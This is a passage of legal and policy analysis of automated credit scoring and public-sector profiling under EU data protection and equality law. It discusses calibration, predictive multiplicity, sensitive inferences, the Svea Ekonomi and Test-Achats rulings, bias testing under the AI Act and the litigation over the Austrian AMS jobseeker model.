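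A German ruling from before the GDPR shows what exclusion would mean. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a businessman's attempt to stop a credit agency from storing a bad rating of him. Becker (2011) explains in *Zur Haftung für kreditbeeinträchtigende Bonitätsauskünfte*, a commentary on liability for damaging credit reports, that the court treated the rating as a value judgement based on true facts, and therefore as protected opinion. In Becker's view, such a rating would be unlawful only if it differed blatantly from what others conclude from similar facts. On that approach, the nurse could not challenge a 12% score if the lender had recorded her phone, her move and the hour correctly.

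Zuiderveen Borgesius and Hallinan (2020) argue in *Opinions can be incorrect! In our opinion* that the accuracy principle does cover opinions. Their summary for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *Why the accuracy principle should apply to opinions*, defines an opinion as facts put through an "interpretative framework" to produce new, probable facts. Both the original facts and the framework can be defective. People trust a doctor's diagnosis more than a layperson's, even when both have seen the same symptoms, because medical training is a better framework. A credit model is a framework in this sense, and poor calibration is a defect in it. The German lawyer Thomas Helbing, in his commentary *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, similarly treats whether a trait really correlates with ability to pay as a question of accuracy. He also expects more of credit agencies than of companies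 that compile marketing profiles.

In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, applies the legal principle of accuracy to a model's outputs as well as its inputs, but does not require every output to be correct. Organisations should label predictions as "statistically informed guesses", record how they produced them, note any flaws they find in the model, and check regularly whether it still works as the population changes. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of Britain's 2025 data protection reform.

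Labelling can make a score harder for applicants to challenge. The ICO considers that a diagnosis that later proved wrong does not make a patient's file inaccurate, since the file correctly records what the doctor thought at the time. A lender could likewise argue that "the model gave 12% on 3 May" is true whatever the model's faults. This argument is reasonable if the lender keeps the score only as a record of a past decision, but much weaker if the lender uses it to make a new decision, because the score's purpose is then to estimate the risk.

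The accuracy principle is therefore better read as covering bad calibration, at least as a duty of the controller. Recital 71's call for sound statistical procedures supports this. But an applicant can hardly enforce the duty, because her rights do not extend to the statistics behind her score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules* reports that Austria's highest administrative court took that view in June 2026 of the macroeconomic figures a credit agency uses in its scores, since the figures alone are not personal data.

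A poor fit is the hardest error to bring under the accuracy principle. The nurse's best argument is that her data are incomplete, because Article 16 also lets people add missing information, depending on the purpose of the processing. Helbing notes that incomplete data can be inaccurate if they create a false impression. Her fifteen years in one job are relevant to a loan. But Article 16 does not make clear what the lender must do with the added information, and the lender might file her statement without recalculating the score.

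### Who has to prove what

Häuselmann and Custers conclude from several European and national rulings that a person must offer objectively verifiable evidence of the correct data. The European Court of Human Rights used that phrase in a dispute over a Moldovan's recorded ethnicity, and Dutch and German courts apply similar tests to data such as a school record or a date of birth. Nobody can meet this standard for a prediction. The nurse, for example, cannot prove today that she will repay in 2029.

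The Court's later decision in *Deldits* may help a little. The evidence that an applicant can "reasonably" be asked to provide could include payslips and a record of earlier repayments. But the refugee in that case was correcting an entry about his present identity, and the Court did not consider forecasts.

Häuselmann and Custers propose reversing the burden of proof. If someone contested an automated inference, the controller would have to correct it as requested or stop using it, unless the controller could show that its own interests prevailed. They prefer this to the right to reasonable inferences because they expect controllers would simply assert that their methods are reliable. They also prefer it to a proposal by Ausloos, Veale and Mahieu to keep the person's version alongside the controller's, because that might change nothing in practice.

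The reversal would help the nurse, because the lender would have to defend its choice of three traits over her job. But it would also let any applicant demand a score of 0%, and the lender could usually answer that it has a strong interest in avoiding losses. The dispute would then be about whose interests weigh more, not whether 12% is accurate. Requiring the controller to show that its scores are calibrated for people like the applicant would be closer to the purpose of Article 5(1)(d).

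### When equally good models disagree

Even a lender that tests its model carefully may find several others that perform just as well. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied how often such models give the same person conflicting predictions. They used two measures:

- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if an organisation replaced its model with one particular competitor.
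- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of the competitors.

Suppose the lender has two alternatives to its model. The first would reverse the decision for 50 of 1,000 applicants, and the second for 60 others. The discrepancy is 6% and the ambiguity is 11%.

*Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports results from data about American defendants scored by COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Among models within one percentage point of the best accuracy, switching from the best model to another changed up to 17% of predictions (the discrepancy), and 44% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one model (the ambiguity). On the data about violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. These are worst-case figures, because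 the researchers searched for models that disagreed. Two models trained in the ordinary way would probably conflict less.

An ambiguity of 44% also means that a company could produce conflicting explanations for 44% of its predictions. An applicant who learns that her phone counted against her may have received a more favorable prediction if the lender had chosen a different model, but she can't learn this from an explanation of the model it used.

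Later studies moved from yes-or-no predictions to probabilities, which suit credit better. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts the people whose risk estimate changes by at least a chosen amount, δ, when a nearly equal model replaces the original. With δ set at four points, this could include an applicant whose estimate drops from 12%, which would mean refusal, to the lender's 8% threshold. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) also measures how much predictions disagree on slightly altered versions of a person's data. An auditor could use this measure to identify applicants whose result depends heavily on the choice of model.

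*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests a way to reduce the conflict, based on an algorithm by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein. Suppose one model gives 300 people a 12% risk of default and another gives them 6%. Whatever the group's actual default rate, at least one model must be wrong by three percentage points or more. The algorithm corrects the model that is further from the outcomes, then looks for another set of people on whom the models differ. Given enough data, the models end up agreeing about almost everyone.

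This weakens the claim that the law must accept disagreement between models. But the method requires data on who defaulted, which the lender does not have for people it refused. It also cannot resolve disagreements about very small groups, such as the ten nurses with all three traits. For them, a refusal may depend on a developer's arbitrary choice, and the GDPR does not expressly require the lender to check for this or disclose it.

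### Whether statistics alone can justify a refusal

Philosophers have debated a similar question about trials. In 1986, Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a case in which an unidentified taxi causes an accident in a town where one company runs six of the ten taxis. The company is 60% likely to be responsible, yet most people think it should not have to pay on that basis alone. Thomson's explanation was that a court needs individualised evidence, which is causally connected to what happened. A witness who saw the taxi's colour has such evidence, because the colour caused the witness's belief. The company's share of the market has no such connection to the accident.

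David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a different account in 2012. They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. The witness's testimony is sensitive, unlike the market share. They doubt that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake, and defend the distinction because of its effect on incentives. If courts punish people because of a group's statistics, an individual gains less by obeying the law, since the same evidence will count against her whatever she does.

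Critics such as Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan defend a qualified version of the view that proof in court is a matter of probability. DNA evidence seems to support them, because its strength depends on how rare a genetic profile is in the population. Defenders of sensitivity can answer that DNA evidence is sensitive, because an innocent person's DNA would very probably not have matched.

The case against bare statistics is weaker for lending than for trials. A court looks back at what someone did and may blame her for it, whereas a lender has to decide before the borrower has repaid or defaulted, and a refusal is not a punishment. Thomson's objection applies better to the fraud scores that Ola gave its drivers, because an accusation of fraud is about the past. The argument from incentives does apply to loans, since a score based on missed payments gives people a reason to pay on time, while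 one based on having a prepaid phone gives them a reason to change phones. This is a reason to prefer some data to others, but it does not make the 12% inaccurate.

### How predictable individual lives are

The disputes about fit and multiplicity would matter less if better models could predict almost exactly what each person will do. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with thousands of variables collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. The organisers scored them on families whose results they had held back, using

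*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Simple models with four variables did almost as well.

A company such as a lender can profit from a pattern with a low *R*², even though the pattern barely helps predict what any one person will do. Separating borrowers with the three traits (12% of whom default) from everyone else (about 3.8%) gives an *R*² of only about 0.003, partly because defaults are rare, but refusing the 1,000 applicants still saves the lender 500*g*.

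Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length to find out why prediction had failed. In a 2024 paper, they concluded that unpredictability should be expected in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets, partly because important events happen after data collection ends or are never recorded. Richer data do help with some outcomes. Germans Savcisens and colleagues used techniques from language models to train a model called life2vec on the life events of millions of Danes, and it predicted early deaths considerably better than earlier methods. Neither result shows how predictable loan defaults could become, and models have improved quickly since. But a better model would mostly help by dividing the 1,000 applicants into smaller groups with different rates, and it still could not use information about a job loss that has not happened yet.

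### What an applicant can contest

If an applicant contests an automated refusal by promising to repay, the lender has no reason to change her score, because 88% of the people in her group would keep the same promise. She has a stronger case if she challenges something the lender can check. The nurse, for example, can add that she has been in her job for 15 years, explain why midnight is a normal time for her to fill in forms, and ask the reviewer to reassess her risk.

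If the lender's policy allows the reviewer only to check whether the three traits are correct, the applicant can contest only those traits, even though Article 22 gives her the right to contest the decision. A reviewer who accepts the 6.3% estimate can approve the loan without finding that the 12% figure was wrong.

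## Sensitive inferences, proxies and discrimination law

A well-calibrated score can still be unlawful. The lender never asks applicants about their ethnicity, but prepaid phones and recent moves may be more common among people who have just arrived from abroad, so the three traits it uses could be a proxy for ethnic origin. Data protection law limits the use of data that reveal certain sensitive traits, and equality law limits decisions that put people with a protected trait at a disadvantage.

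### Data that reveal a trait indirectly

Article 9 prohibits the processing of personal data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. A private lender would usually need explicit consent to process such data, because Article 9's exceptions do not include an ordinary contract or a legitimate interest, the two grounds a lender would most like to use.

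In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called *OT*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation are special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could often work out someone's sexual orientation from it. The Court applied Article 9 even though its wording, data "concerning" sexual orientation, suggests a more direct link than "revealing" does. It reasoned that the GDPR itself defines health data as data that "reveal" someone's health, and that a narrow reading would have weakened the protection.

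In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), about Facebook's tracking of its users on other websites, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that visiting a site can reveal a sensitive trait even if the user types nothing into it. It left the German court to decide when that happens. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) criticized this for giving companies little guidance. The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data unless an exception applies. A lender that buys twenty traits in one package could need explicit consent for all of them because one is sensitive.

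*ND v DR* (2024), a Court of Justice of the European Union case known as *Lindenapotheke* after a German pharmacy, concerned non-prescription medicines sold on Amazon. Customers gave their names, addresses and the products they wanted, but many people buy painkillers for a relative or to keep in a cupboard. According to *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, a commentary by the law firm HÄRTING, the Court's Advocate General wanted judges to consider all the circumstances and ask whether the data showed someone's state of health with some certainty. The Court set a lower threshold, holding that the orders were health data even if the medicines were intended for the customer only "with a certain degree of probability".

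### Wrong inferences and weak ones

The ban on processing sensitive data covers wrong inferences as well as correct ones. In both *Meta* and *Lindenapotheke*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the controller was looking for anything sensitive. In December 2025, the Court applied this to an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) explains that a claim about a person's sex life is sensitive data even if it is untrue. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), adds that the marketplace must identify such advertisements before publishing them. Covering wrong inferences makes sense, because an employer who rejects a man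 after a model wrongly labels him gay harms him as much as if the label were true.

It is harder to decide whether data are sensitive when they support only a weak inference. Suppose that 10% of the lender's applicants belong to an ethnic minority, but 25% of those with a prepaid phone do. An applicant with a prepaid phone is two and a half times as likely to belong to the minority as applicants in general, but still probably does not. The judges in *Lindenapotheke* did not say how probable the inference must be. If any increase in probability were enough, nearly every fact about a person would be sensitive, including her surname and where she buys groceries. If the inference had to be more likely true than false, having a prepaid phone would not be sensitive on its own, but it might be in combination with other traits.

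The lender could argue that the three rulings do not cover its data. They concerned a partner's name, a visit to a website on a sensitive subject and an order for medicine, which all mean something to a human reader, and none involved a correlation that only a model could find. But the lender could not defend itself by saying that it never tried to infer anyone's ethnicity, because the controller's aim does not matter.

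An organisation would be in a much worse position if it recorded a sensitive inference about someone. Austria's national postal service estimated individual residents' party affinities, and Austrian courts treated these estimates as data on political opinions, although they were only statistical guesses. The best reading of the case law is that a sensitive label in someone's file always counts as sensitive data, however unreliable it is, but that it remains unsettled whether ordinary traits also count when someone could calculate such a label from them.

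According to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have limited most of Article 9 to data that "directly revealed" a trait. The Commission dropped this limit before it published the proposal in November 2025. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, quotes the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, as saying she was "quite relieved".

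The Commission's proposal kept the new exception for developing and operating AI. In comments published by the Council of the European Union, Latvia objected that an exception for one technology could fragment the law. The objection has some merit, because a lender could use the exception for a machine-learning model but perhaps not for a simple points table that uses the same data.

### How well models infer sensitive traits

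In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of more than 58,000 American Facebook users who had shared their profiles and the pages they "liked". Given the Likes of one gay man and one straight man, their model could tell which was which 88% of the time. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing black from white Americans, and 85% when distinguishing Democrats from Republicans. The model had few obvious clues, as fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked pages that were explicitly about being gay.

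The 88% is the model's success rate on pairs, not the share of its labels that would be right. In a group of 10,000 men, 500 of them gay, a model of about this quality could flag 400 of the gay men, but it would also flag about 1,900 of the 9,500 straight men. Only 17% of the men it flagged would be gay. If Article 9 covered only inferences that are more likely true than false, a company could compile this list of 2,300 names without breaching it.

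Language models can make such inferences from ordinary writing, without task-specific training examples. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked it to infer traits such as age, sex, income and place of birth. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Models have improved much since then.

Later studies examined inferences that models make without being asked. Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández found in 2025 that chatbots infer a user's demographic group from stereotypical cues in a conversation. For some groups, the models kept relying on the stereotype even after the user had explicitly claimed a different identity. A controller may therefore be processing an incorrect sensitive inference that it never requested and that isn't recorded in any database field.

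In February 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used language models to extract personal details from pseudonymous posts and match them to other accounts by the same people. In their best result, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. Identifying people matters as much as inferring their traits, because Article 9 applies only to identifiable people. Under the Court's test, data are sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive trait from them. The same customer emails could therefore become special category data as models get better at deducing such traits.

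### Direct and indirect discrimination

Equality law regulates the decision itself. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait than a person in a comparable situation. An organisation can justify this only in a few cases listed in law. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral rule that puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a rule if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

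EU anti-discrimination directives protect different traits in different areas of life, as Haipola points out in a university thesis on automated decisions. Their lists of protected traits also differ from the list of special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR.

| Trait | Special category data under the GDPR? | Protected at work by EU directives? | Protected in goods and services generally? |
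|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age | No | Yes | No |
| Disability | Yes, as health data | Yes | No |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political opinion | Yes | No | No |
| Choice of web browser | No | No | No |

Many countries protect more traits than this, and so does the revised *Consumer Credit Directive* (2023), whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. It forbids credit conditions that discriminate on any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as language, age or political opinion, though lenders may set different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

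A postcode rule shows how indirect discrimination works. Suppose 9% of past borrowers in District A defaulted, compared with 3% in District B. The lender now scores applicants by district alone and refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 8%, so it refuses everyone in District A. Of its 10,000 applicants, 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority, and the rule excludes most of them because they live in District A.

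| | Minority applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| District A (refused) | 600 | 1,400 |
| District B (accepted) | 400 | 7,600 |
| Share refused | 60% | 15.6% |

The lender treats neighbours alike and holds no data on ethnicity, yet it refuses minority applicants almost four times as often as others. This is a strong case of indirect discrimination. It would be direct discrimination only if the lender chose the rule because of ethnicity.

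The lender would then have to justify the rule. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, and postcodes help to achieve it, but the rule is not justified if a less harmful one would work as well. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants in District A have a steady salary and a default risk of 4%, while the other 800 have a risk of 16.5%. If 400 of the 600 minority applicants there have a steady salary, a lender that checked salaries in District A would refuse 20% of all minority applicants and 6.7% of the others. It would also make more profitable loans. The postcode rule is therefore not necessary. The salary rule still refuses minority applicants three times as often as others, so the lender would have to justify that too, but a court would find it harder to name a better alternative.

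An applicant has to produce facts that suggest discrimination before the lender has to justify anything. To do that, she would need figures like those in the table, which only the lender could compile. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to the employer's information about the person it hired, although a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer.

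### When sound statistics are no defence

Insurers long charged men and women different prices because, on average, women live longer and young men have more car accidents. A 2004 directive required equal prices but let member states keep the differences if accurate statistics supported them. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged this exception, and in 2011 the Court of Justice declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

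The Court reasoned that the EU's legislators had chosen equal treatment of men and women in insurance as their goal, and that an exception without a time limit could defeat that goal indefinitely. It did not dispute the statistics, nor did it say that pricing by group averages is wrong in general. Its adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, came closer to that view. She argued that sex merely stands in for causes such as habits and working life, and that nobody would accept health insurance premiums that varied with skin colour because of differing skin cancer risks.

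Charging men and women the same premium raises prices for the lower-risk group. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of female and male drivers, with average claims of €300 for women and €500 for men. A common premium has to be €400 to cover the claims, so each woman pays €100 more than her group's average. If a third of the women leave, the premium has to rise to €420, which may drive out more of them. Supporters of statistical decisions can fairly say that careful women are subsidising reckless men. The common premium also subsidises careful men, who paid for other men's accidents when premiums depended on sex.

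Insurers may still use traits that correlate with sex. The Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow them to price by engine size, even if more men drive powerful cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. A company can make the same argument for a prepaid phone only if it can show that owning one helps predict repayment for reasons other than the kind of people who own them.

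A Finnish case applied similar principles to credit scoring. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area when he tried to buy building materials online in July 2015. It would have accepted a woman, or a man whose first language was Swedish, in his place. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, lists the factors behind the score as gender, age, language, place of residence and their combined effect. The company had not assessed the man's own finances.

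Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal called this direct multiple discrimination, prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018 and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine if it continued. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports a separate order under data protection law, which required the company to change how it assessed creditworthiness and explain the logic of the assessment to the complainant.

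The tribunal criticised the company for judging the man by group statistics, and the same criticism could apply to the lender's 1,000 refusals. But the man won because several of the traits it used were protected, and a ruling against all group statistics would make credit scoring impossible. The defensible principle is that a lender may not use a protected trait in place of evidence about someone's finances that it could easily have obtained.

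The emphasis on combined effects also goes further than EU law. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a rule cannot discriminate on two protected traits combined under the employment directive if it does not discriminate on either trait alone. Machine-learning models use such combinations to make predictions, so this gap matters more for a complex model than for a simple rule.

### Harm alongside a protected group

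The electricity company CHEZ put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the claimant could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered from the measure alongside the group it targeted. In the postcode example, the 1,400 other applicants in District A might use the same argument. This makes it easier to find a claimant, since a person harmed by a proxy can challenge it without belonging to the group it stands for.

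CHEZ's policy also rested on a group-level inference. Some people in the district had tampered with meters, so the company treated every resident as a suspect. The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges, but told them to consider how offensive and stigmatising the measure was. It also noted that the high meters affected all residents, including those who had never tampered with a meter. Such a policy could be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it because of stereotypes about Roma.

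The Danish finance company Jyske Finans asked customers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association for extra proof of identity. In 2017 the Court found no direct or indirect ethnic discrimination, because country of birth does not by itself determine ethnic origin and the rule did not disadvantage any particular ethnic group. If the lender's three traits disadvantage immigrants in general, immigrants claiming ethnic discrimination would probably have to show that the burden falls especially on people of a specific ethnic origin.

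### Groups that no law protects

Many algorithmic groups have nothing to do with ethnicity or sex. Tobias Berg and colleagues reported in 2020 that simple data about a German online shop's customers, such as device type, email provider and time of order, predicted non-payment slightly better than a credit agency's score. Someone who is refused a loan because of her browser cannot usually claim discrimination, unless the browser is a proxy for a protected trait. The Court of Justice has been reluctant to add new protected grounds. In *Kaltoft* (2014), it held that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination because of obesity, although obesity can sometimes amount to a disability.

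The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued in 2022 that the law should protect such groups. One traditional reason for protecting ethnicity or sex is that people cannot change it, or should not have to in order to get a job or a home. Wachter's theory of "artificial immutability" extends this reason to groups made by algorithms, because their members have no more control over the outcome than if the trait were inborn. People can in principle change their browser, for example, but they do not know that it counts, never chose to join the group, and may find that the group is defined differently in the model's next version. Some groups are so vague or strange that no word for them exists.

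Wachter's theory explains well what is wrong with refusing an applicant for reasons that nobody could have anticipated. But much of the immutability it describes comes from secrecy, and a better explanation of the decision would remove it. If the lender tells an applicant that a contract phone would have got her the loan, she can switch to one. That supports the right to an explanation more than it supports a new protected ground. Wachter could answer that people should not have to rearrange their lives to suit a model, and that the next lender's model may use different criteria.

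Equality law also responds to a history of exclusion that affects many parts of people's lives. Users of a particular browser have no such history, and being refused a loan does not mark them as inferior. This objection to protecting them is weaker if most lenders buy the same model, because those lenders would then refuse the same people.

The greatest difficulty is limiting which algorithmic groups can claim protection. Every lending rule disadvantages the people it refuses, so if any such group could claim protection, lenders would have to justify every rule they use. This protection would be much the same as the right to reasonable inferences, which legislators could adopt directly without having to decide whether groups such as users of a particular browser are comparable to ethnic minorities.

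### Testing for bias without breaking the law

The lender can calculate the 60% and 15.6% refusal rates only if it knows who belongs to the minority. Equality law gives it a reason to find out, but Article 9 forbids it to process data on ethnicity unless an exception applies. A model that doesn't use ethnicity can still disadvantage the minority, because the postcode carries much of the same information.

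The lender could guess applicants' ethnicity from their names, but it would then greatly underestimate the real gap in refusal rates. Suppose the lender correctly flags 80% of minority applicants and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that the errors are unrelated to where people live. It would flag 800 minority applicants and 450 others, and would measure a refusal rate of 44% for the flagged group and about 17% for everyone else. The guesses would also be special category data, including the 450 wrong ones.

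The AI Act of 2024 addressed the conflict only for developers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess consumers' creditworthiness. Article 10(5) let them use special category data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted AI part of the Digital Omnibus, replaces that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the developers and users of other AI. A recital calls correcting bias a substantial public interest, which connects the permission to an existing exception in Article 9 of the GDPR.

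The processing must be strictly necessary, as the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had urged in a joint opinion summarised by the National Law Review. Article 4a also sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
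- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Developers of high-risk systems must also examine their training data for bias, and the recital lets them start using sensitive data for this before their main duties apply. For everyone else, Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to test. A lender that rents a scoring model may check whether the model disadvantages a minority, but does not have to. A company that fears what a test would show has little reason to run one, unless equality law makes it more expensive not to test.

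The conditions also create practical problems. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop the lender from sharing the data with an outside auditor or with the model's supplier, who may be the only one able to correct the model. Deleting the data protects people against misuse, but the lender may have to collect it again when it retrains the model. Article 4a also does not oblige applicants to state their ethnicity, and those who volunteer it may differ from those who do not.

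A test can still reveal something that the lender could not otherwise know. Suppose that among its past borrowers from District A, 5% of those in the minority defaulted and 10.7% of the others did, for an overall rate of 9%. The postcode rule would then refuse minority applicants because of their neighbours' defaults. The lender could not accept the minority applicants and refuse the others, since that would be direct discrimination against the others. It would have to find a neutral trait, such as a steady salary, that separates good payers from bad ones in both groups.

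## What happened when public bodies scored people

Private lenders rarely publish the weights in their models, so outsiders can seldom check how much a protected trait counts against someone. Researchers know more about several systems that public bodies in Austria, the Netherlands and France used to score jobseekers and benefit recipients. A developer's documentation, freedom-of-information requests and official inquiries allowed them to study these systems.

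### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to start using a statistical model in January 2021 to sort every jobseeker into one of three groups. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) describes what each group was meant to get.

| Group | Condition | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work in the next 7 months | Little, because these people would probably find work anyway |
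| B | Everyone else | The most, including expensive training |
| C | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work in the next 24 months | Cheaper support, mostly from an outside organisation |

The AMS argued that its expensive programmes did not significantly improve the prospects of people in groups A and C.

The model's developers, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published the weights of one version. It decides who belongs in group A among newly unemployed people with complete records for the previous four years. The model adds up the weights for a person's traits and converts the sum, *z*, into a probability:

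chance of work = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

Everyone starts with 0.10. The model subtracts 0.14 for being a woman, 0.13 for being aged 30 to 49 (or 0.70 for being 50 or older), 0.67 for a health impairment and 0.05 for citizenship of a country outside the EU. It also subtracts 0.15 for care duties, but only for women. It adds 0.16 for citizenship of another EU country and 0.28 for a completed apprenticeship. The head of the AMS justified counting care duties only for women by saying that they had hardly any effect on men's job prospects in the data.

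One example is a 35-year-old Austrian man who has completed an apprenticeship, works in services and lives in a district with a good job market. He has worked steadily for four years, apart from one short spell of unemployment. That spell adds 0.65 to his sum, perhaps because people who move in and out of work, such as seasonal workers, tend to find their next job quickly. His sum is 0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.90, which gives him a 71% chance. In the table, his group traits change but his training and work history stay the same.

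| Jobseeker | Sum | Chance of work | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.90 | 71% | A |
| Woman without care duties | 0.76 | 68% | A |
| Woman with care duties | 0.61 | 65% | B |
| Woman with care duties and non-EU citizenship | 0.56 | 64% | B |
| The same woman at the age of 50 | −0.01 | 50% | B |

The last three would be in group C instead if their long-term chances were below 25%, but that is unlikely given their short-term chances.

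Sex and care duties together lower the score by six percentage points, enough to move the woman from group A to group B. Since the AMS planned to spend most on group B, she would have received more help because of the deductions. Similar deductions could harm a woman whose long-term chance is just above 25% by pushing her into group C. The developers did not publish the weights for that calculation, so outsiders cannot work out how often this would have happened.

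According to the results they published, the model put 21% of women and 39% of men with complete records in group A at the start of their unemployment, and 5% of women and 3% of men in group C. It put people with gaps in their records in group C far more often, including 29% of those in Vienna with fragmented careers.

The model is an unusually clear example of group-level inference because everyone with the same combination of traits got the same score. For people with complete records, there were 81,000 possible combinations. Of about 440,000 past cases, 4% (some 17,600) fell into group C, and the prediction was right for 85% of them. The other 2,600 or so people in the group found the work that the model predicted they would not find.

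The AMS defended the deductions as reflecting the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Allhutter and colleagues objected that the model could help preserve that reality. If people whom employers avoid get less support, fewer of them find work, and the next version of the model is trained on those results.

A later evaluation, *Algorithmic Profiling*, published by the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, undermined the reason for the groups. It found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for people with low prospects than for those with medium ones. It concluded that moving money from the low group to the medium group would not bring the efficiency gains that the AMS expected. The AMS had predicted who would find work, but to spend its budget well it needed to know whose chances its programmes would improve.

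### Five years of litigation over Article 22

Austria's data protection authority investigated the model on its own initiative and banned it in August 2020, effective January 2021. The authority found that the AMS needed a law that expressly permitted this kind of profiling. It also found a breach of Article 22, because advisers might base some decisions on the score alone. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, ruling that advisers made the final decision.

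Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment two weeks after the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling. It held that a score can be an automated decision even if an adviser has the last word, provided that the score is decisive in assigning the jobseeker to a group. This can be so even if advisers are trained not to accept the score unquestioningly. The AMS calculated and used its own scores, whereas SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, so the Austrian judgment supports applying the SCHUFA ruling to a lender's internal scores.

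The court also found nothing in the law on the employment service that would satisfy Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law, so the system was probably unlawful if the score was decisive. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had not established how advisers used the score.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS a second time. PPC Land reports that the court based its ruling on the role of advisers, who had to interview each jobseeker before deciding, could see why the model had assigned the person to a group, and had to correct the result if they disagreed. The software could not reverse their corrections, and managers monitored how often advisers made them. The court also found that people in group C could use 90–95% of the support measures, though not the expensive specialist training.

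This is weaker evidence of human control than it appears, because the AMS never made the system compulsory nationwide. The court could examine a voluntary pilot, instructions and safeguards, but not what thousands of advisers would do under time pressure. Allhutter and colleagues note that advisers using a similar system in Poland rarely changed its classifications. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had required more of Uber, which had to show what its reviewers did in the drivers' own cases.

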